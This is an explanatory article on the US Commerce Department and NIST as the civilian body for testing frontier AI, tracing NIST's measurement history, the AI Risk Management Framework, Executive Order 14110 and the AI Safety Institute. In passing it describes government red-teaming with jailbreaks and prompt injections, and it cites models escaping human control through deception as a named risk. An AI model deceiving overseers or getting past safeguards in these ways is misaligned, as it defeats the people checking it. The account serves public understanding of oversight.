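# The Commerce Department and NIST as the civilian home for US frontier AI oversight

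## What Commerce and NIST do, and what overseeing frontier AI requires

The US Department of Commerce, the cabinet department for trade and industry, includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A small center within NIST tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, some of them before public release, and is the federal government's main civilian body for that work. The center opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and federal documents from late 2026 use it instead of "AI".

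The secretary of commerce is responsible for the center, the bureau that licenses exports of sensitive technology, and the bureau that helps American companies sell abroad. Can an agency that Congress built around voluntary standards credibly test frontier AI in that setting? Could it also run a government program to build such systems?

### Frontier AI and the case for a government role

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models are hard to oversee largely because they are general-purpose. The same model can write software, explain a chemical synthesis and operate other programs for its user, so a developer trying to make its model better at programming will usually also make it better at finding security flaws in other people's programs. Models also keep improving, so every new model may pass a test that separated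 strong models from weak ones last year, and a numerical threshold in law can become outdated just as fast.

People who want the government to oversee this work mostly start from a conflict of interest. A developer decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell, while strangers suffer part of the harm if it is wrong. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding national standards. AI companies largely police themselves. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading ones for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration did not say how it would check on them. Another argument for government oversight is that judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon can require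 facts that only the government has.

The argument for government *leadership* is different and usually rests on competition with China. A frontier program, meaning a government-led effort to build frontier AI or direct its development, appeals to people who expect the technology to decide economic and military power and do not want to leave it to a few companies. The Trump administration shares that expectation. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race in which whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. But people who believe in the race can also conclude that, if American companies are already ahead, the government should remove obstacles for them, and the administration has leaned that way for most of its term.

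### The bureaus under one secretary

In *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, Congress established NIST as "a science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". The agency keeps the national standards of measurement, calibrates instruments, and sells reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. It also advises the government on standards policy and helps industry groups agree on technical rules. The verbs in its list of functions are "assist", "facilitate", "cooperate", "advise" and "coordinate", and none of the functions lets NIST order a private company to do anything.

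Congress went further and wrote this restraint into law for NIST's work on standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. In that work, NIST may not require specific solutions or tell companies how to design their products. Federal, state, tribal and local agencies may not use the information companies share for that purpose to regulate them, though companies must still report what other laws require. These provisions do not cover AI testing, but they show the bargain behind NIST's relations with industry, in which companies talk to it openly in part because it cannot punish them.

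NIST's mandate on AI follows the same pattern. In a 2021 section of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, Congress told the agency to advance standards and guidelines for AI and to write a voluntary risk management framework. It allowed NIST to support benchmarks and auditing methods and, from 2022, to set up testbeds to find out how AI systems fail. It also authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, though an authorization only permits Congress to provide money later. The section does not create the center, so the executive branch largely decides its name, priorities and place in the hierarchy.

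Commerce exercises its power to compel through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that BIS maintains a list of controlled items but also has authority over nearly everything else of US origin. It can refuse a license for an unlisted product if the buyer has a military use for it or is known to be spreading weapons.

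The rules also apply inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the release counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and the company needs a license if shipping the technology there would require one. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 44 percent of them for Chinese nationals.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any license application submitted to BIS and have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree with Commerce, they can appeal through a series of committees to a cabinet-level board and then to the president. Military and nuclear officials therefore already have a formal say in how Commerce uses one of its strongest powers. That power is limited to exports and gives BIS no general authority to make a developer fix a model or delay its sale to Americans.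 It is unclear how firm this limit is for AI, since a model offered over the internet can reach foreign users on its first day.

The International Trade Administration (ITA) has nearly the opposite job. It promotes American exports other than farm goods, and it investigates unfairly priced imports. ITA also handled export licensing until 1985, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Reagan administration moved licensing out of the agency to separate it from promotion. Both functions stayed in Commerce.

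AI has brought them close again. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages of American AI, which US officials would then present to foreign buyers. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reported that Commerce chose 33 groups in November 2026, led by 19 companies, including Microsoft. The selected groups get marketing help but not a contract. They also get priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). A department that might have to report a dangerous flaw in an American model is therefore also promoting American models to foreign buyers.

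The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) matters least here. It advises the president on telecommunications policy and manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies. It can influence AI policy through advice, but it has no power to license AI developers.

### Four jobs that "oversight" runs together

People who call for "oversight" of AI may mean that the government should write standards, test models, order companies to act, or build and run AI systems itself. These jobs require such different powers and resources that an agency's success at one is weak evidence that it can do another.

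Writing standards takes expert staff, patience and a reputation for fairness. It takes little computing power, and it requires no coercion because a voluntary standard binds no one until a law or contract adopts it. Legislators do adopt such standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Washington State bill, HB 2157, under which a company that follows NIST's AI risk framework, or a comparable international standard, would be presumed to comply with the statute. The weakness of this method is that reaching consensus among companies, researchers and governments can take longer than developing the next generation of models.

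Testing a model means running it on tasks that reveal what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a NIST recruitment notice from December 2025, describes the range of testing the center does. Its staff try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which hide hostile instructions in material the model reads. They measure how well models discover software flaws and write code to exploit them, and they assess models' abilities in chemistry and biology. They also check the test methods themselves, such as whether one AI model can reliably grade another's answers.

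Some of this work overlaps with writing standards. With NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do.

A tester needs specialists, computing power, secure facilities and access to the model. It needs legal authority only if a developer refuses to cooperate, and NIST described companies' participation in pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, as voluntary. Without that authority, a tester that is refused access has to wait for the release and can then examine only the version available to any customer.

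An agency needs a statute to order a company to delay a release, repair a safeguard or stop an export. It also needs investigators, lawyers, penalties and an appeals process. BIS has all of these for exports. When it denies a license, it must give the legal basis and say what changes would lead it to reconsider. An agency that issued orders based on AI tests would need results that could withstand a similar challenge from the company, a stricter standard than results must meet to help a cooperative developer improve its product.

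Building or running frontier AI takes far more money and infrastructure than evaluating it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimated that creating an industry-scale model from scratch would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a program that only evaluates models would need millions a year for computing. The estimate predates the models of late 2026, so the gap may well be wider now. A builder also needs data centers, electricity, and security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the finished model. A government could instead direct private developers through contracts. It would then have less to build itself, but it would still need a large budget and officials able to judge the work.

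The nearest existing federal effort, the Genesis Mission, applies AI to science and centers on the Department of Energy's national laboratories. NIST, which does not run the program, joined in August 2026 through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

### Four conditions of credibility

A government test of an AI model is useful only if others have reason to believe the result and someone has the authority to act on it. Its credibility depends on the testers' technical competence, their access to the model, and their independence from anyone with a stake in the result.

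Testers' skill matters more in this field than in most kinds of inspection, because a poor test tends to miss dangers. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack for an unskilled tester may write one for a skilled attacker, and the tester will have wrongly certified that the danger is absent. Skilled people are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also own shares in the companies they would have to test.

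Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. They may get the finished product a few days before launch, or an earlier version with weeks to study it. They may test the model only with its safeguards on, or also with them removed, which shows what a user could do if the safeguards failed. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer makes the final decision on these terms.

An AI tester must be independent of both companies and government officials. A tester that relies on developers' goodwill for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if no one asks it to. According to ABC News, critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that closer White House control of the center could lead officials to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought it could bring the center prominence and money. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards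 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, assigns it both to evaluate American models for national security risks and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties can conflict, because a damaging finding about an American model would help the foreign regulators the center is assigned to resist.

Authority means that a bad test result can change what happens next. The tester does not need this authority itself if another body can restrict or delay the model and must respond to the findings. Publishing the findings is a weaker substitute, because customers and legislators can react only to what they are allowed to read.

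These conditions can conflict. If a tester has the power to punish, developers who used to volunteer information may start sending it through their lawyers. Congress could solve that by making access compulsory, but the tester would then lose some of the frank technical exchange that makes the present arrangement useful.

### For and against a civilian home

Supporters of a civilian home usually argue first that a civilian laboratory can publish its methods, so outside researchers can repeat the tests and find mistakes, which they cannot do with classified results. They add that companies trust NIST because of its long record of restraint. They also argue for keeping oversight away from intelligence agencies and weapons programs. An intelligence agency that learns a model can break into computers may want to use that ability as well as guard against it, and foreign governments will be slower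 to adopt a testing standard that comes from an American weapons program.

Opponents reply that NIST has no power to compel and little experience with secrets. NIST does lack that power, but this comes from its statute and has little to do with being civilian. BIS, also a civilian agency, can block a sale, and the civilian highway safety agency sets binding rules. Congress could give an AI tester similar powers, but doing so would somewhat reduce the trust that makes NIST attractive.

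The harder objection is that some of the work is secret. NIST describes the center's role as leading "unclassified evaluations", in coordination with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists argues that much of the work needs no classified information, but concedes that some staff may need clearances, for instance to find out whether a model can reveal specific secrets. The more the government's concern shifts from general safety to particular weapons and cyberattacks, the more of the work is classified, and the more a civilian tester has to rely on the agencies it was supposed to be separate from.

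In December 2026 the center has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. It still works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its officials have begun to answer informally to the White House.

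## NIST as a measurement agency, 1901 to early 2023

Congress founded the agency in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it NIST in 1988. Its scientists kept the country's units of length, mass and electricity consistent, so that a volt in Boston was the same as a volt in San Francisco. For most of its history, the agency had little to do with software. NIST scientists still tend to ask first what they can measure about a new technology, and people who want NIST to test AI are mostly counting on that habit.

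### How NIST makes a measurement

Before chemists can measure lead in drinking water, for example, they have to define what counts as lead. The definition could include only the dissolved metal or also the particles floating in the water, and the same glass can give different results under the two definitions.

Laboratories check their instruments against NIST's reference materials. To make one, NIST analyzes a large batch with methods whose errors it understands well, then sells it in small units with a certificate. A laboratory that gets the wrong answer for the sample knows that the error is its own. The equivalent in computing is a reference data set, such as a collection of photographs of people whose identities the testers already know.

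A protocol sets the rest of the procedure, including how to collect and prepare the water and how many times to repeat the reading. Several laboratories then follow the protocol on portions of the same material without knowing the correct result. If their results differ widely, the protocol probably leaves too many choices to the operator.

Judging that disagreement requires each laboratory to state its uncertainty. Suppose the instrument contributes an uncertainty of 0.12 micrograms per liter and sample preparation contributes 0.09. If the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15. The laboratory doubles this to get a range that should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time, and reports 10.0 ± 0.3 micrograms per liter.

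Now a second laboratory reports 10.9 ± 0.5 for the same water. A common check divides the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty: 0.9 / √(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.5. A value above 1 means the gap is bigger than the stated uncertainties can comfortably explain. At least one laboratory has made a mistake or understated its uncertainty. The second laboratory would have passed if it had reported ± 1.0, but its result would have been less useful.

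The first difficulty in measuring AI is defining what to measure. Chemists agree on what lead is, but "dangerous" and "trustworthy" can mean many things, so a precise test can still measure the wrong thing.

### Standards that nobody has to follow

Most American technical standards come from private organizations in which companies, researchers and officials negotiate a common rule. Circular A-119, a policy document from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines a "voluntary consensus standard" as one developed through an open process that balances interests and provides due process and a right of appeal. The process must also reach consensus, which means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after the group has considered objections.

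The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 put the government's preference for these standards into law. Federal agencies must use them instead of inventing their own, unless using them would be, in the circular's words, "inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical". An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to OMB. The act also made NIST responsible for coordinating federal work on standards and on checking whether products meet them.

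NIST does write some binding rules. Its Federal Information Processing Standards become mandatory for civilian federal computer systems once the secretary of commerce approves them (NIST, 2016). Private companies may ignore these standards, but many follow them, partly because they want to sell to the government.

NIST stays out of regulation partly to keep companies willing to talk to it, and partly because a laboratory that issued penalties would have an interest in defending its own test results. NIST learned in the 1950s how much trouble even an accurate test of one company's product can cause.

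### The battery additive

The bureau did a little testing for agencies that policed false advertising and mail fraud. In 1952 this work cost $25,000, or 0.05 percent of the bureau's budget, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history.

One of the products was AD-X2, a powder that the California businessman Jess Ritchie sold as a way to revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had found none that helped. AD-X2 was mostly sodium and magnesium sulfates (Glauber's salt and Epsom salt). Ritchie still had many satisfied customers, and their batteries may well have improved. His instructions told users to charge the battery slowly and in cycles, which can revive a battery without an additive.

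In 1952 the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's procedure. Staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result, citing a late change to the rule for adding water.

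The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the product that fall. Staff of a Senate committee on small business announced that the results supported Ritchie, though MIT had reached no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The MIT group had used acid so dilute that it is found only in nearly dead batteries. The bureau could reproduce only one of the group's eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles.

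President Dwight Eisenhower's new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, took Ritchie's side. In February 1953 the Post Office ordered a stop to Ritchie's mail for fraud, then suspended the order three days later after Weeks intervened. In March the Commerce Department forbade the bureau to give the public information on battery additives and told Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate that the bureau's scientists were not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated that April, states on its cover that only the Department of Commerce may release it.

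As many as 400 bureau staff threatened to quit, and the head of its weapons work warned that departures would set back the country's guided missile program. The president of the National Academy of Sciences refused to organize a review of the battery tests unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks agreed to let him stay on April 17, a day before Astin was due to leave, and permanently reinstated him in August. In October the Academy's committee called the bureau's battery testing excellent and found the evidence adequate to support the bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit".

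This case is mainly about independence. The president could legally dismiss Astin at will. Astin kept his job because outside scientists could withhold something Weeks needed, and because the military depended on the bureau's staff. A director with less useful allies might well have lost the job for good. Astin's predecessor had resigned under attack from the House Un-American Activities Committee, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*.

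The affair also shows that a correct result can have little effect without authority behind it. The Post Office canceled its fraud order in August 1953. A Federal Trade Commission examiner ruled in 1955 that customers' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and the full commission dismissed the case the next year, leaving Ritchie in business.

Weeks did have one good argument, which was that the bureau's findings could lead other agencies to shut a small company down, even though the bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products. When a senator put a similar point to Astin, he replied that "we are a fact finding organization". The distinction is real, but it would have made little difference to a company whose mail had been stopped. A second committee proposed that the secretary and the director divide responsibility for commercial product tests, with the bureau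 handling only the science. The bureau eventually gave up such tests, which had once got its director fired. NIST returns to this kind of work when it tests a named company's AI model.

### Two encryption standards

NIST's best and worst experiences with outside expertise both come from cryptography. In the 1970s it adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with a 56-bit secret key. The original proposal had a 64-bit key, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, pushed for the shorter one. Removing 8 bits cut the number of keys an attacker would have to try by a factor of 256.

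In 1997 NIST began an open competition to find a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked cryptographers everywhere to attack them. The five finalists were MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In October 2000 NIST proposed Rijndael, the work of two Belgians. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) gives NIST's reasons.

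AES is now built into Wi-Fi and much of the web's security. The competition helped NIST meet two of the conditions of credibility, competence and access. The world's best codebreakers could examine every candidate in full and had a professional interest in breaking their rivals' designs, so NIST did not need to employ them. Frontier AI developers keep their models secret and replace them within months, so outsiders cannot study them this way. NIST could still run an open competition to find good test methods for AI, though AES took nearly five years from the first announcement to the final standard.

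NIST handled a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG very differently. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers for its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. The NSA contributed Dual_EC to an industry standard, and NIST included it in its guidance in 2006.

The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. It holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *s*Q and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate. It also computes *s*P, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number. Recovering *s* from *s*Q is thought to be infeasible.

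But suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to *d* times Q and kept *d*. That person can take one output and recover *s*Q by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *sd*Q, which equals *s*P, and this gives the person the next secret number and lets them compute every later output.

Cryptographers pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published its guidance. In 2006 others showed that the output was also slightly biased. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more digits, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said no fix was necessary. NIST offered a way to generate other points, but required any product seeking its validation to use the NSA's. More than 50 validated products or components included the generator.

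In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to plant weaknesses in commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology then published a review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which included separate opinions from outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and also that NIST's staff had sincerely believed there was none. A NIST employee told the experts that the agency had considered whether a trapdoor existed, when it should have considered whether to standardize anything that could contain one.

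NIST lost its independence on Dual_EC largely because it lacked the relevant expertise. Its participants knew a different branch of cryptography and concentrated on the random number generators from that branch, leaving the elliptic curves to the NSA. No one had to threaten them, because the Defense Department already used Dual_EC, the NSA vouched for it, and NIST had too few people able to dispute the NSA's judgment.

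The reforms addressed both problems. NIST directed another $6 million to cryptography and related security work and promised to disclose comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it (NIST 2015). It also removed Dual_EC from its guidance. The process NIST adopted in 2016 requires it to credit other agencies for any algorithms their employees designed. However, the law still requires NIST to consult the NSA and sometimes keeps the names of NSA staff secret. The reforms therefore depend on NIST having enough experts to reject bad advice. That need became an issue again in 2026, when the NSA took a larger part in AI testing.

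### Face recognition, with numbers

NIST's face recognition tests are probably its closest precedent for testing AI models. Developers submit algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on government photographs that most developers could not obtain. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people to see whether the algorithms made more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others.

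In the simplest use, an algorithm compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen in advance, the system classifies them as showing the same person. Testers measure the false match rate by comparing photographs of *different* people and calculating the share of pairs that reach the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, in which the system fails to match two photographs of the same person.

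The testers used one threshold for everyone because nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group so that every group has the same false match rate, which hides the difference a traveler or border officer would experience.

For one of the more accurate algorithms, imperial_002, the threshold was 1.381120, with a target of 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The testers compared men aged 35 to 50 with other men of the same age group and country of birth, since an impostor would probably choose the passport of someone similar. Among Somali men they made 1,733,116 comparisons, and the published rate of about 0.0068 implies roughly 11,700 false matches:

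11,700 / 1,733,116 ≈ 0.0068, or 1 in 148.

At the rate for Polish men, the same number of comparisons would have produced about 59. The table adds two other countries and a second algorithm, yitu_003, developed by a Chinese company.

| Country of birth (men aged 35 to 50) | False matches, imperial_002 | False matches, yitu_003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 29,500 | 1 in 30,900 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,140 | 1 in 9,120 |
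| China | 1 in 977 | 1 in 33,900 |
| Somalia | 1 in 148 | 1 in 398 |

The first algorithm's rate was about 30 times higher for Chinese men than for Polish men, and about 200 times higher for Somali men. The second had no such problem with Chinese faces, so that gap is not inevitable. Grother and colleagues thought the faces used in training might matter, but did not test for causes. They did check whether mislabeled photographs or a small sample could explain the Somali result, and concluded that neither could.

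The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, stressed that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on American police photographs had a false match rate above 1 percent for any demographic group. That is a fair point about absolute risk, but it is weak evidence of fairness between groups, because even the rate of 1 in 148 for Somali men would pass a 1 percent limit.

NIST did not say how large a gap is acceptable. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally set such a limit for any use of biometrics. They published more than 1,200 pages of charts and advised owners of these systems to test their algorithm on their own images.

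The tests score well on competence and on one kind of access, since NIST could run each algorithm millions of times on data it controlled. But NIST could test only what developers chose to send, and they submitted prototypes that might differ from the products they sold. This weakness also applies to testing AI models.

### The World Trade Center investigation

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, an early team of engineers had trouble obtaining building plans and examining the wreckage. Congress responded in 2002 with the National Construction Safety Team Act, which lets NIST enter the site of a building failure, collect evidence and subpoena documents and witnesses. NIST may not use these powers to find fault, and no one suing for damages can use its report as evidence.

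In a 2005 report on the two World Trade Center towers, NIST concluded that the aircraft had cut columns and knocked fireproofing off the steel, and that the fires then weakened the exposed structure until it gave way. In a second report in 2008, it attributed the collapse of a third building, 7 World Trade Center, to fire.

The report on the towers made 30 recommendations, but NIST could not order anyone to adopt them. Private organizations that write model building codes considered them first, and states and cities then decided whether to make those codes law. In 2009, eight years after the attacks, a new edition of the main American model code included several changes in line with NIST's advice, such as an extra stairway in most buildings over 420 feet tall.

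In this case, Congress gave NIST the power to demand evidence but not to require changes, and the investigation still had an effect because other bodies were ready to act on it. A similar law for AI could compel developers to provide their models for testing and leave decisions about release to someone else. But an eight-year delay, though tolerable for stairways, would be too long for models that developers replace several times a year.

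### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, after workshops and two public drafts. The agency wrote it for any organization using AI, such as a bank or hospital. The framework provides a way to organize the work of managing AI risk, without a passing score or certificate.

The framework lists qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, reliability, privacy and fairness, and divides an organization's work into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for the system. "Map" means describing its purpose, its users and the people it could harm. "Measure" means choosing and running tests for those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results. A hospital that bought software to rank emergency patients would put an official in charge of it, identify which patients the software might rank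 too low, test it on past cases, and then repair, restrict or reject it.

Critics can object that none of this measures anything, and the objection is strong when the framework is compared with the five steps for measuring lead in water. The framework defines its qualities in general terms and supplies no reference data or fixed protocol, so two laboratories would have no results to compare and no uncertainty to state. It acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks, and it left each organization to decide how much risk to accept. Two hospitals could follow the framework equally carefully while one used software that misses 1 percent of urgent cases and the other used software that misses 10 percent.

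Defenders can answer that an organization has to decide what to measure before measuring it. A police department that worked through the "map" step before buying face recognition software would have reason to ask about false matches among the people it photographs, and might find that the vendor had tested only for false non-matches. An outside auditor can also check whether an organization did the work it claims.

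The answer shows that the framework can lead to better measurements, but following the framework is not evidence that a particular system is safe. This matters most when a law treats following the framework as a sign of compliance, as the Washington State bill would, because a company could then get legal protection for a careful process even if the result was poor.

The framework also fits software with a specific purpose better than general-purpose models. An organization can map the risks of software that ranks emergency patients because it knows what the software is for. ChatGPT had reached the public only two months before NIST published the framework. The developer of a general-purpose model like ChatGPT cannot list every use in advance, so testers have to look for dangerous abilities by giving the model tasks and seeing what it can do.

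## The AI Safety Institute and its recasting, 2023 to early 2026

Nine months after NIST released its risk framework, President Joe Biden gave the Commerce Department its first duties aimed at the most capable models. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on October 30, assigned NIST a large set of documents to write and, for the first time, directed Commerce to make AI developers report on their work.

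### Executive Order 14110

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and work across many kinds of task. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block them.

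NIST had 270 days to adapt its risk framework to generative AI, extend its secure software guidance to AI models, and start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws.

The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the secretary of commerce had to require developers of dual-use foundation models to disclose their training plans, protections against theft, and red-team test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

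Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for ability. Until Commerce chose better criteria, a developer had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The two main numbers fit together. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at full speed, would reach the threshold for a model in

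10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the training would take longer. But the owner of such a cluster could still train a model above the threshold within weeks, which is a good reason to ask about the hardware too.

Companies told the Department of Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make such reports quarterly.

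Commerce could demand a developer's own test results, but it could not run its own tests without the developer's consent, and it could not delay a release. Until NIST finished its red-teaming guidelines, a developer had to report only the tests it had chosen to conduct, so a careless company could comply by reporting very little.

### Why the institute went to NIST

The order did not mention a safety institute, but two days later Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced one, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), during an international AI safety summit in Britain. The Department of Commerce (2023) said AISI would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". AISI would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and work with similar institutes in allied countries.

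Raimondo justified the choice of NIST by its long history of developing standards. Elizabeth Kelly, one of the main White House officials behind the executive order, moved to AISI as its first director in February 2024 and gave fuller reasons. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, she said that AISI had to combine testing, guidance and research because so much about AI models was unknown. Even developers often could not explain why a model gave a certain answer, or which safeguards worked best. An institute testing such models needs researchers nearby and will need to revise its guidance often. NIST already had the scientists, and it had combined research with guidance when it wrote the risk framework.

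Kelly also presented AISI's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. She said the institute had to be nimble because frontier models were so new and changed so fast, and "it's why we're not a regulatory organization".

After Kelly said that companies have a real incentive to make their models safe, her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government needed its own testers. She answered that the stakes were very high, that laboratories and nonprofits were issuing competing standards, none of them recognized as the best, and that federal agencies knew things about cyberattacks and biological threats that companies did not.

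The last answer is probably the strongest, but it is an odd argument for NIST, because the agencies with that knowledge are those responsible for defense, intelligence, energy, health and homeland security. NIST's role was to let companies reach all of them in one place, without having to hand a new model to an intelligence agency or a regulator.

Congress had already given NIST a mandate to work on AI standards, so Raimondo could set up the institute without waiting for a new law. But a later secretary could remake it just as easily.

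AISI hired the kind of specialist that critics doubted a standards agency could attract. Paul Christiano, its head of safety, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer. By May 2024 the institute had a base in the San Francisco area, which it planned to use for recruiting, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and civil society groups advised it.

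NIST met the 270-day deadline. In July 2024 it published final versions of the nonbinding guidance on generative AI and secure software, and AISI issued a draft of a voluntary guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models, with 7 objectives and 21 recommended practices.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI still needed models to test. Kelly said in the CSIS conversation that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with the institute on testing. A month later, on August 29, 2024, two of them signed formal agreements.

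NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding under which AISI would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks with the developer and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST announced no minimum testing period before launch and no consequence for ignoring the suggestions.

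The agreements fitted a policy that NIST had set out at AISI's first workshop, where it promised to combine "ambitious voluntary measures" with strong standards and evaluation (NIST, 2023). Google, Apple and Meta had also signed up to help AISI develop its guidelines, but a company can comment on guidelines without letting anyone examine its next model. The two memoranda were much more useful to a tester because they gave AISI models to test. By the end of October it had completed its first test of a model before release.

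### How the White House divided the testing

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which his executive order had called for. It made AISI the government's main point of contact for developers and divided the tests by subject and by secrecy.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
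|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | NSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to plan it together; Energy to run a pilot project |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Models acting autonomously | AISI | No agency named |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | AISI, "as appropriate" | No agency named |

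If a developer brought AISI a new model that was unusually good at programming, AISI would test its hacking abilities using public material, and the NSA could test them using classified knowledge of real attacks. The NSA would then share its results with AISI within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If either agency concluded that the model could seriously harm the public, AISI would tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. AISI also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year.

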